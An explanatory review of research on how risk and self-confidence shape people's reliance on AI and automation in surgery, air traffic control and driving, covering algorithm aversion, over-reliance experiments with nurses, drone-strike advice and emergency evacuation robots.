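# How Risk and Self-Confidence Affect Human Reliance on AI in Surgery, Air Traffic Control and Driving

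## Relying on AI in safety-critical work

In safety-critical tasks such as surgery, air traffic control and driving, an error can kill or seriously injure someone. People doing these tasks now work with software that marks anatomy on a screen, warns of collisions or steers. Both the people and the software make mistakes, and the person in charge has to decide, often within seconds, whether to rely on the software or on their own judgment. They can err by following the software when it is wrong or by overruling it when it is right. Psychologists and engineers have studied both errors for more than forty years, first with autopilots and factory control systems and more recently with AI.

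In May 2026, surgeons at a London hospital removed an 11-millimetre tumour from a man's pituitary gland, which sits behind the nasal cavity and directly beneath the optic nerves. They worked through an endoscope, a thin camera inserted through the nose, while an AI system analysed the live picture and helped them recognise nerves and blood vessels, according to The Next Web's *London surgeons remove brain tumour in first AI-assisted operation of its kind* (2026). TechSpot's *For the first time, AI guides surgeons through a brain tumor operation* (2026) reports that the system colour-coded the anatomy that needed protecting. Health officials said that a mistake of even a millimetre in this area can cause blindness, stroke or death. The surgical team stayed in full control, so if the colours had conflicted with the surgeon's own reading of the tissue, the surgeon would have had to decide immediately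 which to trust. The hospital has released no accuracy figures, so outsiders cannot tell whether that happened.

On the night of January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigated, describes the events in the tower in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026). An automatic conflict alert (conventional software, not AI) sounded and would have shown on the controller's radar display. Less than two seconds later, about 20 seconds before the collision, the controller asked the helicopter crew whether they had the jet in sight, then told them to pass behind it. The crew missed part of that instruction because someone in the helicopter had keyed a microphone. They answered that they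 saw the jet and would keep clear of it by eye. The controller agreed and was talking to another aircraft when the two collided. The board concluded that the controller should have issued a safety alert, an urgent warning to pilots, according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB* (2026).

Drivers can have even less time. For example, a driver on a motorway might be using a system that steers the car and maintains its distance from the vehicle ahead. At an exit the lane markings split, and the car begins to follow the wrong line towards a barrier. The driver has perhaps three seconds to take the wheel, and doing nothing is also a decision because the car keeps steering.

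### Reliance, deference and trust

A person relies on a system when they adopt its output, let it act, or leave its output unchecked. Deference is a narrower term for adopting the system's answer in place of one's own, or handing it the task. For example, a surgeon defers to an AI overlay if they thought a nerve lay further left but move the instrument because of where the overlay marks it. If they had already found the nerve before seeing the overlay mark the same spot, they have not deferred.

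Trust is the expectation that a system will help in an uncertain situation where one could come to harm. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) treat trust as an attitude that can lead to reliance, which is a behaviour. A person's beliefs about a system shape their trust in it, trust shapes their intention to rely on it, and they act on that intention if circumstances allow. Many factors can affect whether trust leads to reliance, including workload, self-confidence (a person's belief in their own ability or in a particular answer) and the effort of switching the system on.

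People's trust in a system does not always match their reliance on it. A motorway driver may sincerely say that they do not trust the car to steer, yet watch a video while it does, because the drive is dull and nothing has gone wrong so far. Lee and See also mention operators who trust a system and intend to use it but have no time to engage it. A survey in which people report less trust in AI for dangerous tasks therefore does not show that they would rely on it less.

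### Four outcomes

Once it is known whether an AI system was right, each decision to accept or reject its advice falls into one of four categories. STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026), a summary in a surgical newsletter, describes an experiment in which 19 surgeons judged still frames from robotic gallbladder operations, each with an overlay suggesting where to cut. The overlays were mock-ups, and some were wrong. The percentages below show how often the surgeons accepted or rejected the correct overlays (top row) and the incorrect ones (bottom row).

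| | Person follows | Person overrules |
|---|---|---|
| System right | Correct reliance: 76.9% | Under-reliance: 23.1% |
| System wrong | Over-reliance: 60.6% | Correct overruling: 39.4% |

Over-reliance is following a system, or failing to check it, when it is wrong. Under-reliance is rejecting or not using a system when it is right or performs better than the alternative. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress that over-reliance is an action, not a feeling, and is typically unintentional. They attribute under-reliance to people overestimating their own abilities, or distrusting machines because of past errors or a general discomfort with automation.

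The surgeons' results look more like difficulty in telling good overlays from bad ones than blind faith in the machine. They accepted 76.9% of the correct overlays, only 16 points more than the 60.6% of incorrect ones they accepted, and rejected nearly a quarter of the correct suggestions. Their overall accuracy was 65.4%. The published figures imply about 160 correct overlays and 71 incorrect ones, so a surgeon who accepted every overlay would have been right about 69% of the time. This shows that the freedom to overrule a system adds nothing unless people can tell when to use it. It does not justify accepting every overlay, because the experimenters chose the proportion of wrong ones and a still frame holds much less information than a live operation.

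A weakness of the table is that it scores each outcome separately, so a driver who never looks at the road but arrives safely falls in the top left box.

Over-reliance takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction without checking it against other evidence, as when a surgeon cuts along a misplaced line. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* as an example of omission. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground.

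People can make these errors through automation bias or complacency. Automation bias is using a system's output instead of looking at the evidence oneself. Complacency is monitoring a usually reliable system too little to catch its failures. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, Romeo and Conti (2025) note that researchers disagree on whether these are separate phenomena, and use the terms interchangeably. The distinction is still somewhat useful because the two problems can begin at different times. A surgeon who follows the overlay and ignores the tissue shows automation bias at the moment of decision, while a driver whose attention has slackened over a hundred uneventful trips is complacent well before any decision arises.

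### Information, recommendation and action

Systems also differ in how much of the work they take over. Romeo and Conti use a standard division of human information processing into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Systems can automate any of these stages. Information support covers the first two, as the Washington conflict alert did when it drew attention to a problem but left the remedy to the controller. Decision support also recommends an action, and the car that steers carries the action out.

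A European air traffic trial separated the first two kinds directly. Unmanned Airspace's *SESAR JU JARVIS tests AI for conflict resolution with new airspace entrants* describes eight controllers, each with over ten years' experience, who handled simulated traffic under several set-ups. One set-up gave them a tool that only detected conflicts, and another added an AI, trained on real controllers' decisions, that advised them on how to resolve the conflicts.

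How a person relies on an AI system depends on whether it provides information, recommends an answer or acts by itself. If it only provides information, the person still has to work out an answer. If it recommends one, the person can accept it without forming their own. If it acts by itself, the person can rely on it by doing nothing, while overruling it takes effort and speed.

In practice, informing and recommending are hard to separate. An overlay that colours an artery red also implies where not to cut. Perhaps for this reason, developers have started cautiously. In *Computer Vision for Real-Time Anatomical Navigation in Neurosurgery*, an early clinical evaluation in pituitary surgery, the AI's output appeared on a secondary monitor as a teaching aid, and the main surgical picture was left unchanged. The system ran in four of six operations; in the other two, a software fault stopped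 it before surgery began. The developers plan to provide direct decision support as the technology improves.

### How researchers measure reliance

Researchers measure different behaviours, which may explain some of the apparent conflicts between their results. In the simplest experiments, participants choose either a human or an algorithm as their adviser before the task begins. This choice shows their willingness to hand over the task, but not how they would use a particular piece of advice.

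Other experiments ask for an answer, show the system's answer, and then ask again. With yes-or-no questions, the measure is how often people switch when the two answers differ. With numerical estimates, researchers often compute the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final answer} - \text{first answer}}{\text{system's answer} - \text{first answer}}$$

Suppose a controller expects two aircraft to pass 6 miles apart, sees the system's estimate of 2 miles and settles on 3. The controller has moved three of the four miles towards the system's estimate, which gives a weight of 0.75. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it. The method is less realistic because it forces people to commit to an answer first. At work, many people see the system's output before they have made up their minds.

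A third measure is whether a person checks the original scan or the raw radar data before acting, and for how long. When the system itself acts, researchers record whether the person takes back control after a fault, and how quickly. Noticing the fault can take up most of the time. Homendy cites an experiment in which expert tower controllers took, on average, between 14 and 204 seconds to detect abnormal events; the Washington controller had little more than 20 seconds.

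Eye-tracking shows where people look, which helps with the driver and the video, but someone can look at the road while thinking about something else. Even a detailed record can leave it unclear whether a person relied on the system. The Washington investigators inferred the controller's attention from the aircraft he was talking to at each moment. He recalled spotting the conflict during his own scan, but he spoke up within two seconds of the alert, so it is hard to say whether he relied on it.

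The same person can score high on one of these measures and low on another. For example, a surgeon who would choose a colleague's opinion over an algorithm's may still follow the overlay once it is on the screen.

### Where the question came from

The problem is older than modern AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) wrote about industrial plants and flight decks where a computer ran the process and a human operator stood by. She argued that designers who think operators are unreliable automate what they can and leave operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Those tasks are mostly watching the process and taking over, and automation makes people worse at both. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a source on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Manual skill fades without use. An operator who takes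 over also needs a feel for the current state of the process, and manual operators might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get it. There is no time for this in an emergency, when the process is probably behaving unusually and requires more skill than normal.

Bainbridge called it an "impossible task" for operators to check that a computer is working properly when it was installed because it does the job better than they do. She also knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch the process to manual. Her paper therefore already describes both errors, failing to catch the machine's failures and refusing to use the machine.

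Parasuraman and Riley named these errors in 1997. Use is voluntarily switching automation on or off, misuse is relying on it too much, and disuse is neglecting or under-using it. They also defined abuse, in which designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how this affects the people who work with it. The first three terms spread quickly, and by 2001 *A Framework of Automation Use*, a US Army report by Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, treated them as standard.

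In their account, false alarms are a common cause of disuse. If an alarm catches 99% of dangerous situations and goes off in only 1% of safe ones, but just one situation in 10,000 is dangerous, about 99 of every 100 alarms are false, and people learn to discount them. Something similar may have happened in Washington, though frequent alerts need not be false. Katherine Wilson chaired the investigation's group on air traffic control and human performance. Her *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026) reported that conflict alerts were common at that tower, that desensitisation was a concern, and that the alert took the same form however severe the conflict.

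Parasuraman and Riley listed risk among the influences on whether people use automation, alongside trust and mental workload, but thought that the way these factors interact, together with large differences between individuals, made prediction difficult. Researchers still disagree about what happens as the stakes rise, that is, as the outcome of an error gets worse. There are four main views:

1. People reject better machines when much is at stake, preferring a human even when they know that the algorithm performs better, a tendency known as algorithm aversion.
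2. People defer too much even when lives are at stake, because checking takes time and effort and a system that is usually right stops receiving either.
3. Extra caution is reasonable when much is at stake, because whether to defer depends on what each kind of error would cost as well as on how often the system is right.
4. Self-confidence decides who defers, so that people follow a system when they doubt themselves and overrule it when they do not, more or less regardless of the stakes.

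## The view that people reject better machines when much is at stake

People who hold this view begin with the long record of statistical formulas outperforming human experts. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, cite an analysis of 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour, in which algorithms outperformed people by 10% on average. Anyone who knows that an algorithm does better and still chooses a human is accepting more errors. Those errors do little harm when the task is picking a film, but they can kill someone in a safety-critical task, which is where, on this view, people are most likely to refuse the machine. If so, better systems alone will not make surgery or driving safer, because people will not use them.

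The best evidence comes from two German experiments in which researchers told people that the algorithm was better, paid them according to how well their choice turned out, and varied the stakes.

### Six scenarios with the same odds

In November 2020, Filiz, Judek and colleagues asked 143 students to imagine running a business that offers a service to customers (*The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, 2023). Each student saw one of six services and chose whether an algorithm or human experts would carry it out. The algorithm would succeed 70% of the time and the humans 60%. To avoid any suspicion of cheating, the researchers drew the result from ten playing cards, with seven winning cards for the algorithm and six for the humans. Students received €2 for turning up and another €4 if the service succeeded. Choosing the humans therefore cut the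 expected bonus from €2.80 to €2.40, whatever the service was.

Before choosing, the students rated how serious the decision was, from 0 to 10.

| Service | Average seriousness | Chose the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasts | 5.5 | 76.0% |
| Dating service | 6.3 | 75.0% |
| Recipes for meal boxes | 7.9 | 60.9% |
| Assessing criminal case files | 8.7 | 45.5% |
| Driving service | 8.9 | 52.0% |
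| Reading MRI scans | 9.4 | 54.2% |

In the three milder scenarios, 70.8% of the students chose the algorithm, compared with 50.7% in the three serious ones (p = 0.014). For each extra point of seriousness, the share choosing the algorithm fell by 3.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.5 to 7.3. The researchers had predicted the reverse, because they expected people to think harder when much was at stake and so notice that the algorithm's 70% success rate was higher than the human's 60%.

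Filiz and colleagues call this result the "tragedy of algorithm aversion" because people avoid the better option most often where avoiding it does the most damage. Over 1,000 decisions, the algorithm alone would fail 300 times. If people divided their choices as the students did, there would be about 329 failures in the milder scenarios and 349 in the serious ones. The 29 extra failures in the milder scenarios would be things like boring dates and wet clothes, while the 49 in the serious ones would include car crashes, missed tumours and wrongful convictions.

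The main objection is that the scenarios differ in many ways besides seriousness. Reading an MRI scan is more complex than choosing a recipe, and less familiar to a student. Judging a criminal case raises moral questions that a weather forecast does not. Computers were already forecasting the weather in 2020, while few people had ever sat in a driverless taxi. Any of these differences could have put students off the algorithm.

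The researchers tried to deal with this by dividing the six scenarios into two groups of three in all ten possible ways. Only the division by seriousness produced a difference with a p-value below 0.05, but the division by technological maturity came close. In that division, 52.9% chose the algorithm where the technology was less mature, against 68.5% where it was more mature (p = 0.056). Both divisions put driving and criminal files in one group and dating and weather in the other, and only the MRI scans and the recipes change places. Six scenarios are therefore too few to separate the effect of seriousness from that of maturity.

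They also argue that the 3.9-point slope avoids the problem because it uses each student's own rating and ignores the scenario. This isn't convincing, because each student rated only one scenario. The low ratings came largely from students looking at weather forecasts or dates, so the slope also reflects whatever else is different about those scenarios. The three serious scenarios show no sign of the pattern, since the MRI scans had both the highest rating and the most votes for the algorithm. But with only 22 to 25 students per scenario, that could easily be chance.

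### One decision, two levels of stakes

A better test would keep the decision the same and change only the consequences. In *Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision*, Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2026) did this with 150 students at the same university. Each student played a manager facing a complex business decision and chose between advice from a respected consultant, who was right 60% of the time, and advice from a specialised computer program, which was right 70% of the time. The researchers told half the students that the decision would barely affect the company's profits, and the other half that a wrong decision would damage profits dramatically and could even put the company out of business.

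When little was at stake, 13 of 75 students (17.3%) chose the consultant. When the company's survival was at stake, 23 of 75 (30.7%) did. The difference is 13.3 percentage points, and its 95% confidence interval follows from the usual formula for two independent proportions:

$$\left(\frac{23}{75} - \frac{13}{75}\right) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.307 \times 0.693}{75} + \frac{0.173 \times 0.827}{75}} = 0.133 \pm 0.135$$

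The interval runs from about −0.2 to 26.8 points, so the data are compatible with a very large effect of the stakes and, just barely, with none. The p-value is 0.056, which the researchers call significant at the 10% level, a looser standard than most psychologists use. In their favour, they had predicted the direction this time, and a one-sided test would halve the p-value.

The researchers put more weight on the 99 business students in the sample, among whom the share choosing the consultant rose from 11.5% when little was at stake to 36.2% when a lot was (p = 0.008). They suggest that these students were more comfortable with a business decision. But the stated hypothesis did not mention business students, and subtracting them from the total leaves 51 other participants who went the opposite way, with 7 of 23 choosing the consultant when little was at stake and 6 of 28 when a lot was.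 Those numbers are too small to show a reversal, but they make it risky to rely on the business students alone.

The 2026 experiment corrected the worst flaw of the earlier one and found a smaller difference in the same direction. This is moderate evidence that higher stakes make people somewhat more averse to a better algorithm, although other researchers who varied the consequences of an error found no effect. It is weak evidence for the stronger claim that people reject better machines when much is at stake, because 69.3% of the students who stood to lose a company still chose the program.

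Each student earned €1 for a successful decision, whether the company stood to lose a little or everything, and picking the consultant cost an expected 10 cents in both groups. The researchers kept the pay equal because each student saw only one version and would not have noticed that the other group's pay was different. The higher stakes were therefore only hypothetical. This may exaggerate aversion, because students could indulge a preference for humans at almost no cost to themselves, or understate it, because nobody felt any real fear. The experiment does not show which. None of the participants was a professional or responsible for anyone's life.

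The results also do not show why the students chose the consultant. Some may have thought a disaster would be easier to defend if they had followed a respected expert's advice, as a doctor who fears being sued might. Others may have suspected that the program's failures would be worse than the consultant's, which a success rate alone does not rule out. Researchers have proposed several more general causes of algorithm aversion, some of which explain an effect of stakes better than others.

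### Less forgiveness for a machine's errors

Dietvorst and colleagues argue that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. A driver who decides to leave the usual route and arrives 20 minutes late will probably think little of it, but if a satnav had suggested the detour, many drivers would hesitate to use it again.

They tested this in five experiments with about 2,400 participants. In the first, people looked at the applications of former business students and predicted how well each had done. A statistical model also made these forecasts. Some participants first saw 15 of the model's forecasts next to the true results, some made 15 forecasts themselves and saw how those turned out, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

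People who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who had not, although it would have earned them more ($1.78 on average, against $1.38 for their own forecasts). The result held when people chose between the model and another participant. It also held when they ranked US states by number of airline passengers, a task in which their average error was nearly twice the model's. Across the five experiments, 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. Even these people were less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform, and the difference was statistically significant in three of the four experiments that allowed the comparison.

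Participants' ratings suggest why. In the first experiment, confidence in the model averaged 3.0 to 3.2 out of 5 among people who had not seen its forecasts and 2.5 to 2.6 among those who had. Confidence in their own forecasts hardly changed, even after they had seen themselves make larger errors than the model.

In the biggest experiment, people who had not seen the model perform guessed that it would rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only 6. Those who had seen it perform guessed about 15, so experience made their beliefs more accurate but their choices worse. They still expected the model to get more states exactly right than they would themselves. The model seems to have lost the clear lead in confidence it needed, because people who were equally confident in the model and the human mostly chose the human.

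One of the experiments gives some support to a different explanation, that people's self-confidence determines whether they defer to a model. When the researchers paid for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, instead of within 5, fewer people chose the model. Their confidence in the model was no lower, but the easier target had made them more confident in themselves.

Dietvorst and colleagues did not test whether people reject better machines when much is at stake. They never varied how serious the consequences were, and the most anyone could lose was a few dollars. To apply their results to surgery, one has to assume that errors in dangerous work are more visible or more memorable. That is plausible, since a self-driving car crash is more likely to make the news than a bad film recommendation. But reluctance to forgive an algorithm's errors cannot explain either of the German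 results, because none of those students had seen the algorithm fail.

The effect also depends on people recognising the errors. The surgeons who followed misplaced gallbladder overlays presumably did not see most of them as mistakes, and so had little reason to distrust the system. In the experiments Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) report in *Algorithm Appreciation*, people preferred algorithmic judgment to human judgment. They complain that other researchers cite the 2015 paper as if it measured how often people use algorithms in general, when it measured what happens after people see an algorithm err.

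### The kind of task

Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Let the Machine Decide*, summarise six experiments with over 56,000 participants on which tasks people will hand to an algorithm. Their main finding is that people trust algorithms more with tasks they see as depending on measurable facts than with tasks they see as a matter of opinion or intuition. In one experiment, they advertised financial or dating advice from either a human or an algorithm. Click rates for financial advice were similar, at 1.8% for the human and 1.6% for the algorithm, but for dating advice they were 2.1% and 0.5%.

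People's reliance on an algorithm depends on how they think of a task as well as on the task itself. In another experiment, people predicted the value of a stock index with an algorithm's help. Those who had read that share prices depend on numerical indicators scored 0.41 on a measure of reliance, and those who had read that prices depend on feelings and intuition scored 0.22. The gap almost closed (0.40 against 0.36) among people who had also read that algorithms can make art and recognise emotions.

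Castelo and colleagues also report that people seem less willing to rely on algorithms for tasks with serious consequences, such as diagnosing or treating a disease. This finding was not the main focus of their research, and it has the same weakness as the six-scenario experiment, because tasks with serious consequences differ from other tasks in many other ways.

The kind of task, as distinct from its stakes, does not seem to explain the German result. Click rates showed the strongest preference for a human in dating, yet three quarters of the German students chose the algorithm for the dating service. Filiz and colleagues also divided their scenarios by how much each called for human skills such as empathy, and the students chose the algorithm about 61% of the time in both groups of scenarios. The German students knew the odds and were choosing for customers, while people who clicked on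 the advertisements were presumably looking for a partner themselves and were given no success rates. Knowing the odds may outweigh a vague sense that machines do not understand love.

Both groups conclude that wording can reduce aversion. Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2020), a summary of the same research by Castelo and colleagues, describes an advertisement for algorithmic dating advice that drew more clicks once it stressed the benefits of quantifiable data. Filiz and colleagues advise companies that sell medical or investment algorithms to use neutral words and avoid pointing out general risks unnecessarily. This advice is questionable for safety-critical work, because playing down the danger might make people readier to accept a better machine but would presumably also make them readier to accept a worse one.

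### Decisions about life and death

A third group of experiments concerns decisions that most people regard as moral. In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, Bigman and Gray (2018) surveyed about 240 people in the United States and Canada on who should make life-and-death decisions on the road. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated a human driver at 4.33 for acceptability and a computer program at 2.80. The gaps were similar for parole decisions and missile strikes.

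In the surgical scenario, a child had been hit by a car. An operation could save him from probable paralysis but had a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody could reach his parents. Participants read that either a doctor or a computer system decided to operate. Those who read that the child died rated the doctor at 2.81 and the computer at 1.91. A different group, who read that he recovered completely, rated the doctor at 3.43 and the computer at 2.71. People objected to the computer even after it had made the right decision, so fear of bad outcomes cannot fully explain their objection.

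Bigman and Gray think that people want whoever makes such a decision to have a full human mind, able both to think and to feel. Participants who saw less of a mind in the decision-maker gave lower ratings. But in a more direct test, when the researchers gave the computer an expressive voice and had it say that it could feel emotions, its acceptability hardly changed (2.43, against 2.29 for a flat-voiced version). They suspect that the voice was unsettling, which cancelled out any benefit. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) propose instead that people expect algorithms to look only at outcomes, and object to this when a decision involves a moral trade-off, as when a car has to weigh its passengers' safety against that of pedestrians.

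These experiments show strong resistance when lives are at stake, but they do not show that higher stakes increase that resistance. Bigman and Gray never compared their dilemmas with trivial decisions, and they acknowledge that the same aversion might exist outside moral decisions. The ratings also measure acceptability, not reliance.

People also object mostly to machines having the final word. When the researchers asked 100 people who should decide about the child's operation, 4 chose the computer, 32 chose the doctor, and 64 chose the doctor with advice from the computer. Most AI in hospitals is advisory, including the system that colour-coded anatomy for the London surgeons. Self-driving cars are closer to the option that only 4 people chose, in which the computer decides.

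### How much better the machine has to be

Bigman and Gray's last experiment is the most useful for judging the view as a whole because they varied how well the machine performed. They asked 201 people to choose between the doctor and the computer for the child's case. When both had a success rate of 75%, only 7% chose the computer. But 72% chose it when its success rate was 95% and the doctor's was still 75%. Most people gave up their preference for a human once the machine was clearly better, although more than a quarter still chose the doctor, who failed five times as often.

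The advantage affected ratings only when participants could compare decision-makers side by side. In a second version, each participant rated only one decision-maker, after reading that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average. Raising the decision-maker's success rate from 75% to 95% made no detectable difference to the ratings. An average doctor scored slightly higher than the 95% computer (2.94 against 2.63, p = 0.067). Outside the laboratory, people rarely get this comparison. A patient usually meets one surgeon and hears about one system, often without any accuracy figures.

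Together with the German results, these numbers suggest that people prefer a human but will accept a machine if its advantage is large enough. With no advantage, 7% chose the machine. With a 10-point advantage, 54% of the German students chose it to read MRI scans, and with a 20-point advantage, 72% of Bigman and Gray's participants chose it for the operation. This is only a rough comparison, because the participants, tasks and payments all differed, but it shifts the question to how much better a machine has to be, and whether people demand a bigger lead when more is at stake. The two German experiments cannot show whether they do, because the algorithm's lead was always 10 points. *Beyond Algorithm Aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) also treats the choice as a trade-off between better outcomes and keeping control of the decision.

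Some recent evidence suggests that the discount can disappear. In a preregistered online experiment reported in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025), people evaluated answers to economic questions, with varying information about whether a human or an algorithm had written them. They did not systematically favour the human answers. A bad answer could not harm anyone, so supporters of the first view can say they would expect this result when little is at stake. People may also have become used to algorithms since the earlier experiments. In the German studies, the share choosing the worse human adviser was 39% in 2020 and 24% in 2024. However, the tasks were different, and Filiz and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the second task being simple and transparent.

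## The view that people defer too much even when lives are at stake

Most of the evidence for algorithm aversion comes from people choosing an adviser before they have heard any advice. At work, the system is often already running and its answer is on the screen. People who hold the second view think that the worst errors happen in this situation, and that danger does little to prevent them. Even a nurse who cares a great deal about a patient can accept a wrong prediction, because there is no time to check it or because the nurse checks it and cannot tell that it is wrong. If this view is right, putting a person in charge of a dangerous system protects the public less than it seems to, because the person will tend to repeat the machine's mistakes.

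### Nurses and misleading predictions

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, engineers at Ohio State University, asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to assess patients remotely. Each participant rated their concern about the patients in ten historical intensive-care cases from 0 to 10. According to the university's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the screen always showed the patient's vital signs and lab results. Depending on the experimental condition, it also showed an AI's estimate of how likely the patient was to need emergency care, AI annotations highlighting relevant data, both, or neither.

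In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the researchers report that participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, but 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

A fall of more than 100% sounds impossible, but it makes sense given how the researchers measured performance. They compared each change in concern with how well participants told emergencies from non-emergencies without AI:

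$$\text{change in performance} = \frac{\text{shift in concern in the right direction}}{\text{gap between emergencies and non-emergencies without AI}}$$

Suppose that, without AI, people rate their concern at 7 on average for emergency patients and 3 for stable ones, a gap of 4 points. If a misleading prediction lowers their concern about an emergency patient from 7 to 3, performance falls by 4/4, or 100%. If their concern drops to 2.2, performance falls by 4.8/4, or 120%. A fall of over 100% therefore means that people worry less about an emergency patient than they normally would about a stable one, not that they got every case wrong.

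The worst predictions did more harm than the best ones did good. Even so, if every prediction were either as good as the best or as bad as the worst, ratings would still improve on average as long as fewer than about 36% were bad (taking the midpoints, 60 ÷ (60 + 108)). But this average weights all shifts in concern equally, and worrying a little more about a patient who is already getting attention does not make up for missing someone who is about to collapse.

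Participants also made mistakes in easy cases. The algorithm performed poorly on some patients whom people judged easily by themselves. When participants saw its misleading predictions next to the same data, they consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa.

The annotations could highlight data that did not support a wrong prediction, but they had very little influence on participants' ratings when the screen also showed the prediction as a solid red bar. Follow-up analyses suggest that participants could not reliably recognise when the AI was wrong. The researchers argue that the AI's predictions changed how people thought about the patients, and they do not attribute the result to laziness. This is one reason they want hospitals to test people and AI together before using a system.

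### Random advice on drone strikes

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, went further and gave people worthless advice. In a simulated drone campaign, participants saw eight aerial photographs for 650 milliseconds each, with a symbol on each one marking the people there as enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall which symbol it had carried. After a robot gave its own answer, the participant answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

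Before the trials, the researchers showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike, to make them take the task seriously. The robot told participants it could make mistakes. Over 12 trials, it disagreed with a random half of their initial answers, and they never learned whether they had been right.

| | In the laboratory (135 students) | Online (423 US adults) |
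|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Kept their answer when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Reversed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

People also reversed the decision to fire or withdraw in over 60% of disagreements. The robot's appearance made little difference. Online, people reversed 67.9% of their answers when a talking humanoid disagreed and 65.1% when a plain machine disagreed by text box. The accuracy figures in the bottom row cover only the trials with a disagreement. Those were half of all trials, and people almost always kept their answer in the other half, so accuracy over the whole task fell by roughly half as much, or about 9 points in the laboratory and 12 online.

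Following the robot was more reasonable than it looks. Participants were unsure of what they had seen, with an average confidence of about 55 out of 100, and those online thought the robot was better at the task than they were (3.8 against 2.9 on a five-point scale). Given that belief, it was reasonable to switch to the robot's answer when it differed from their own. The belief was wrong, but participants had little chance to find this out.

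Holbrook and colleagues suggest that participants could have inferred from the robot's frequent disagreement that it was faulty. But a person who is right 72% of the time and a robot that is right 90% of the time would still disagree in about 32% of trials if their errors were independent (0.72 × 0.10 + 0.28 × 0.90). In about one in six runs of 12 trials, they would disagree at least six times. So even an attentive participant could easily have mistaken this random robot for a highly accurate one.

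One visible effect of the stakes was that people were less willing to change their minds when they had first identified civilians than when they had first identified enemies. The researchers interpret this as reluctance to kill, which counts against the idea that people stop thinking about consequences once a machine has given advice. However, the reluctance was far too weak to protect them from bad advice.

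### Following a robot out of a fire

The nursing and drone experiments took place at a screen, whereas Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) staged a fire for *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each volunteer to a conference room, supposedly to fill in a survey and read a magazine article. A hidden researcher steered the robot, which performed badly on the way for half of the 26 people in the main experiment, for example by going into the wrong room and driving in circles.

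After each volunteer closed the door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteer came out, the robot was pointing towards an exit at the back of the building rather than the marked doorway they had come in through. All 26 volunteers followed the robot.

The 13 people who had seen the robot perform badly were remarkably forgiving, especially compared with the participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, who lost confidence in a statistical model after seeing its errors. But this does not show that people will follow a machine into danger, because the robot was pointing to an exit. In a real fire, leaving by an unfamiliar exit can be the right choice. Wagner, one of the researchers, notes in the slides *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations* that people tend to leave by the door they came in through, and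 that many can die where a crowd jams. Such a robot would be used partly to send people to other exits.

In some follow-up trials, the robot had stopped moving earlier and an experimenter had told the volunteer that it was broken. In others, it pointed to a dark room blocked by furniture, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in. Of all 42 volunteers, 37 followed the robot, 2 waited with it for instructions and 3 used the marked exit, Robinette told R&D World (*Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?*, 2016). The follow-up results are more worrying, but they come from very few people. Wagner's slides list six for the trials with incorrect guidance.

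People were much less forgiving of a robot's mistakes in a virtual maze. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) describes two experiments in which online workers had to find the exit of a simulated office building. One experiment offered a cash bonus for speed, and the other simulated a threat to survival. Participants could choose to have a robot guide them, but in some conditions it took a very roundabout route or stopped in a corner. After a poor performance, the share of people who said they trusted the robot dropped by 53%, and people's trust closely matched whether they chose to use it in the next maze.

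Georgia Tech's researchers suspect that the robot became an authority figure in the smoke, when people had little time to think. If so, a more convincing emergency made people more deferential, which is the opposite of what the first view predicts. But the comparison is only suggestive, because the people in the maze decided whether to use the robot before they set off, while the volunteers in the building came out to find it already pointing. The volunteers also rated the fire low for realism, according to Wagner, so they may have followed the robot partly because they thought they were in an exercise. Few of them noticed the exit sign, because they were looking at the robot.

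### Why people stop checking

Psychologists usually explain complacency by limits on attention. The classic account, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), reviewed the experiments and concluded that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention.

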